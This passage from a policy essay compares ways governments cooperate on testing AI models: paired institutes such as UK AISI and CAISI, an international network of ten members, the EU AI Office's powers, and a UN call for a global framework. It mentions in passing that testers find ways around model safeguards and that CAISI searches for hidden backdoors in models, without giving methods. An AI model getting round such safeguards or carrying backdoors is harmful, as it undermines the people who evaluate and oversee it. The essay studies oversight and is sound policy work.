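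However, the count of 45 pairs exaggerates the advantage of a common text, because a few institutes do most of the testing and American companies build most of the best models. Kenya and France could sign an agreement, but neither could give the other early access to an OpenAI model. Seventeen agreements would connect every member to both UK AISI and CAISI and cover most of what the members have to exchange. EU law already connects one of the 45 pairs, France and the EU. Later agreements also take less work than the first, since lawyers can reuse the text.

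Relying on two central institutes is a weakness because their problems affect everyone else. When UK AISI temporarily lost early access to some American models in September 2026, it had less to tell its partners about those models.

A common text is also harder to negotiate. Ten governments have to accept every sentence, and each can ask to soften the ones it dislikes, so the result may be vaguer than an agreement between two.

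### What the Network does that pairs do not

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting every EU member state, they represent 35 countries. The founding mission statement set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion.

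A year later the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS AI research conference, and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the group's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also called public trust vital to AI adoption and announced that Britain would become the Network's coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interpreted the new name as a move towards comparable, scientific methods and away from "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks".

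The Network's work probably changed less than its name. Its testing exercises had focused on methods from the start, and the UK and the US had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. But a group devoted to measurement has less reason to recommend what governments should do about a dangerous result.

The Network's main advantage over a pair is its range of languages and legal systems. Britain and the United States could not easily have tested in ten languages by themselves, or had local reviewers notice that a copyright question made no sense under Canadian law. The Network can also produce guidance that isn't tied to one government, so a testing company can use it in several countries.

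Smaller institutes can lead some of this work. Around the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, three members published papers on questions the group had left open, UK AISI reported:

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI product instead of only the model inside it.
- Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can about their purpose and methods, but withhold dangerous test data and details of successful ways around safeguards.
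- France's institute, INESIA, advised evaluators with limited resources to decide first whose decision a test will inform, then start with light tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

None of these papers required secret information or an unreleased model, so they suited a group of ten. The Network has at times been much slower than a pair. It took 20 months to complete its first guidance document, while UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release. Writing guidance for everyone takes longer than testing one model, so the comparison is a little unfair. But the Network has not published a quick assessment of a new model, which a minister would want when a model appears dangerous.

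### When the partner is a regulator

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can use the EU's AI Act to require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. The Commission can also evaluate the model, demand access to it, and restrict its sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses access or breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

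A partner with such powers does not need to rely on a developer's goodwill. But the powers mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so they are less useful for testing models before release. A company can also keep a model out of Europe.

The AI Office's investigative powers could make developers less open with its partners. When a developer lets UK AISI test a model and the testers find a way around its safeguards, the developer expects to hear about it privately and fix it. If UK AISI also told the AI Office, the finding might become evidence in an investigation. The developer's lawyers would probably ask UK AISI to promise not to share such findings, or advise the company to show the testers less next time.

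The European Commission might also find it hard to share information with UK AISI. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement. UK AISI is not a regulator, so it may not qualify.

A regulator also needs a different standard of evidence, because a company that faces a large fine can go to court, where its lawyers will ask how many tasks the testers ran and who checked the automated judge. The AI Office therefore has good reason to want repeatable procedures and full records, as CAISI's parent agency does. This shared interest would make the AI Office and CAISI natural partners on methods, but Lutnick has also told CAISI to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation.

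The simplest solution is to share methods with the AI Office but keep findings about particular companies separate. The office has already taken part in the Network's exercise on agents, and its arrangement with Singapore provides for joint tests, so its powers don't rule out technical cooperation.

The European Commission already has an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator. According to the European Parliament (2026), the two plan joint training, expert discussions, and studies of topics such as protecting minors and the transparency of online platforms. But Ofcom can fine companies itself, so a company has no reason to expect gentler treatment from either. UK AISI would be a less equal partner for the AI Office, and it depends on the cooperation of companies that the AI Office might have to punish.

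### What the EU and Britain agreed in November 2026

At their summit in Brussels on 20 November 2026, EU and British leaders said they intended to launch a digital partnership early in 2027. *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026), a summary for the campaign group Best for Britain, lists AI, digital wallets and online safety among the partnership's subjects. The leaders also committed to promoting safe and responsible AI development ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

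Shepherd (2026) reported in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that the proposed partnership "could" cover AI safety, quantum computing and secure connections, but that the leaders had yet to confirm how it would work. The joint statement mentions "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", so Britain does not seem to be planning to adopt the EU's AI Act through the partnership.

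AI was not the summit's main topic. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) lists separate explanatory papers on food trade, carbon markets and a youth scheme, but none on the digital partnership.

Canada's partnership with the EU may show what to expect from the British one. According to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), Canada's AI minister and a Commission vice-president chaired its first council in Montréal in December 2025. MLex's *AI, digital identity systems cooperation agreed under EU-Canada partnership* (2025) reported that the two sides signed one agreement on AI and another on digital credentials. If the British partnership follows this model, ministers will meet regularly and have a place to sign narrower agreements. UK AISI and the AI Office could then have their own agreement, perhaps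 limited to methods.

### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

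Guterres gave the UN Security Council more detail the next day, calling for common minimum requirements for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted governments to build on two UN bodies: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives them all the same evidence. He also argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account.

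A year is very little time to agree on a framework, since ten fairly friendly members took 20 months to agree on guidance for one type of test. The framework would also need somebody to do the testing. Neither the dialogue nor the panel is a testing laboratory, so the UN would probably depend on the same few institutes and on developers' consent, at least at first. National governments would have to enforce the rules unless they gave a new body that power.

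Governments can probably work both in pairs and through a global body, as they do in aviation. Nearly every country belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets minimum safety standards. The United States and the EU also have an agreement to accept much of each other's work on certifying aircraft, which saves two capable regulators from repeating tests.

Britain already seems to favour a mixture of bilateral and wider cooperation. It signs bilateral agreements, coordinates the Network, and at the Brussels summit endorsed multilateralism "with the United Nations at its core" (Council of the European Union, *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom*, 2026).

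The table compares pairs with the alternatives.

| | Pair of institutes | The Network | Cooperation with the AI Office | Global framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Kimi K3 report within a week of release | First guidance after 20 months | EU-UK partnership due in early 2027 | UN's target is one year |
| Trust | Enough to share some unreleased models | Enough for joint exercises on methods | Developers may fear that findings will lead to fines | Low between some of the main countries |
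| Coverage | Usually two countries | 35 countries | The EU's 27 countries and the partner | Potentially every country |
| Power to enforce | None | None | Fines and limits on sales in the EU | Not yet decided |

### The countries outside the club

Critics can fairly call the present arrangement a club. The 35 countries in the Network are less than a fifth of the UN's members. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. The Network also doesn't include India, which set up an institute in 2025, or China, which attended the Bletchley summit.

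Guterres argued that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Both arguments apply to the institutes' agreements, though neither speaker was attacking them. If two rich countries write a guideline and eight others adopt it, every government may be expected to follow it, including those that never saw a draft.

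Leaving countries out also makes the tests worse, since an institute with no speakers of Telugu or Kiswahili might not notice an automated judge's errors in those languages. But Kenya's limited role in the Network's exercises suggests that membership alone does not enable a country to run tests. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which would help more than membership.

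China's absence is a different problem, because China has capable models and the means to test them. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities were building their own benchmark to cover problems such as data leaks and false answers. If China and the Network develop their tests separately, Chinese and British scores may be impossible to compare. Without regular contact, Chinese developers such as Moonshot may also have no chance to correct mistakes in a foreign assessment before it is public.

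### Contact with China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI through their governments rather than their institutes. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't mention joint testing. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

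No institute in the Network appears to have an agreement with a Chinese counterpart. One possible partner is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese research organisations formed in February 2025. It presents itself as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, but it is a group of existing organisations, so a foreign institute might find it hard to tell who could approve a joint test.

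Mistrust between the US and China is the main obstacle to a global framework. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) describes fierce competition and American accusations that China has stolen AI technology, although the experts it cites see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. A framework without both countries would exclude the developers of most leading models, so it could achieve only part of what Guterres wants.

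### Why defenders prefer to start small

Defenders of bilateral work reply that the most sensitive work needs trust, which is scarcer in a large group. In the earlier example, two institutes sharing a set of test questions had a nearly 10% chance of a leak in a given year. The chance would be 40% with ten institutes, and a leak would be almost certain if every member of the UN had the questions. A wider body might also include China, and CAISI could not sensibly explain to China how it looks for hidden backdoors in Chinese models.

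This is a good reason to keep some tests within a small group, but not to exclude other countries from everything. Most of what the Network publishes is harmless, and Brazil or India could use its guidance on error margins without adding any risk.

Small groups can also try out methods before others adopt them. Britain, the United States and Singapore ran the Network's first pilot test, and members who joined later exercises could learn from its mistakes. Three institutes can abandon a bad method much more easily than ten can, let alone the UN's 193 member states. But this only answers the criticism that small groups set rules for everyone else if countries that join later can still change the method.

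Some cooperation requires little trust. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has an interest in making AI safer even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. Institutes in both countries could, for example, compare their scores on a public test of an open-weight model without revealing secrets.
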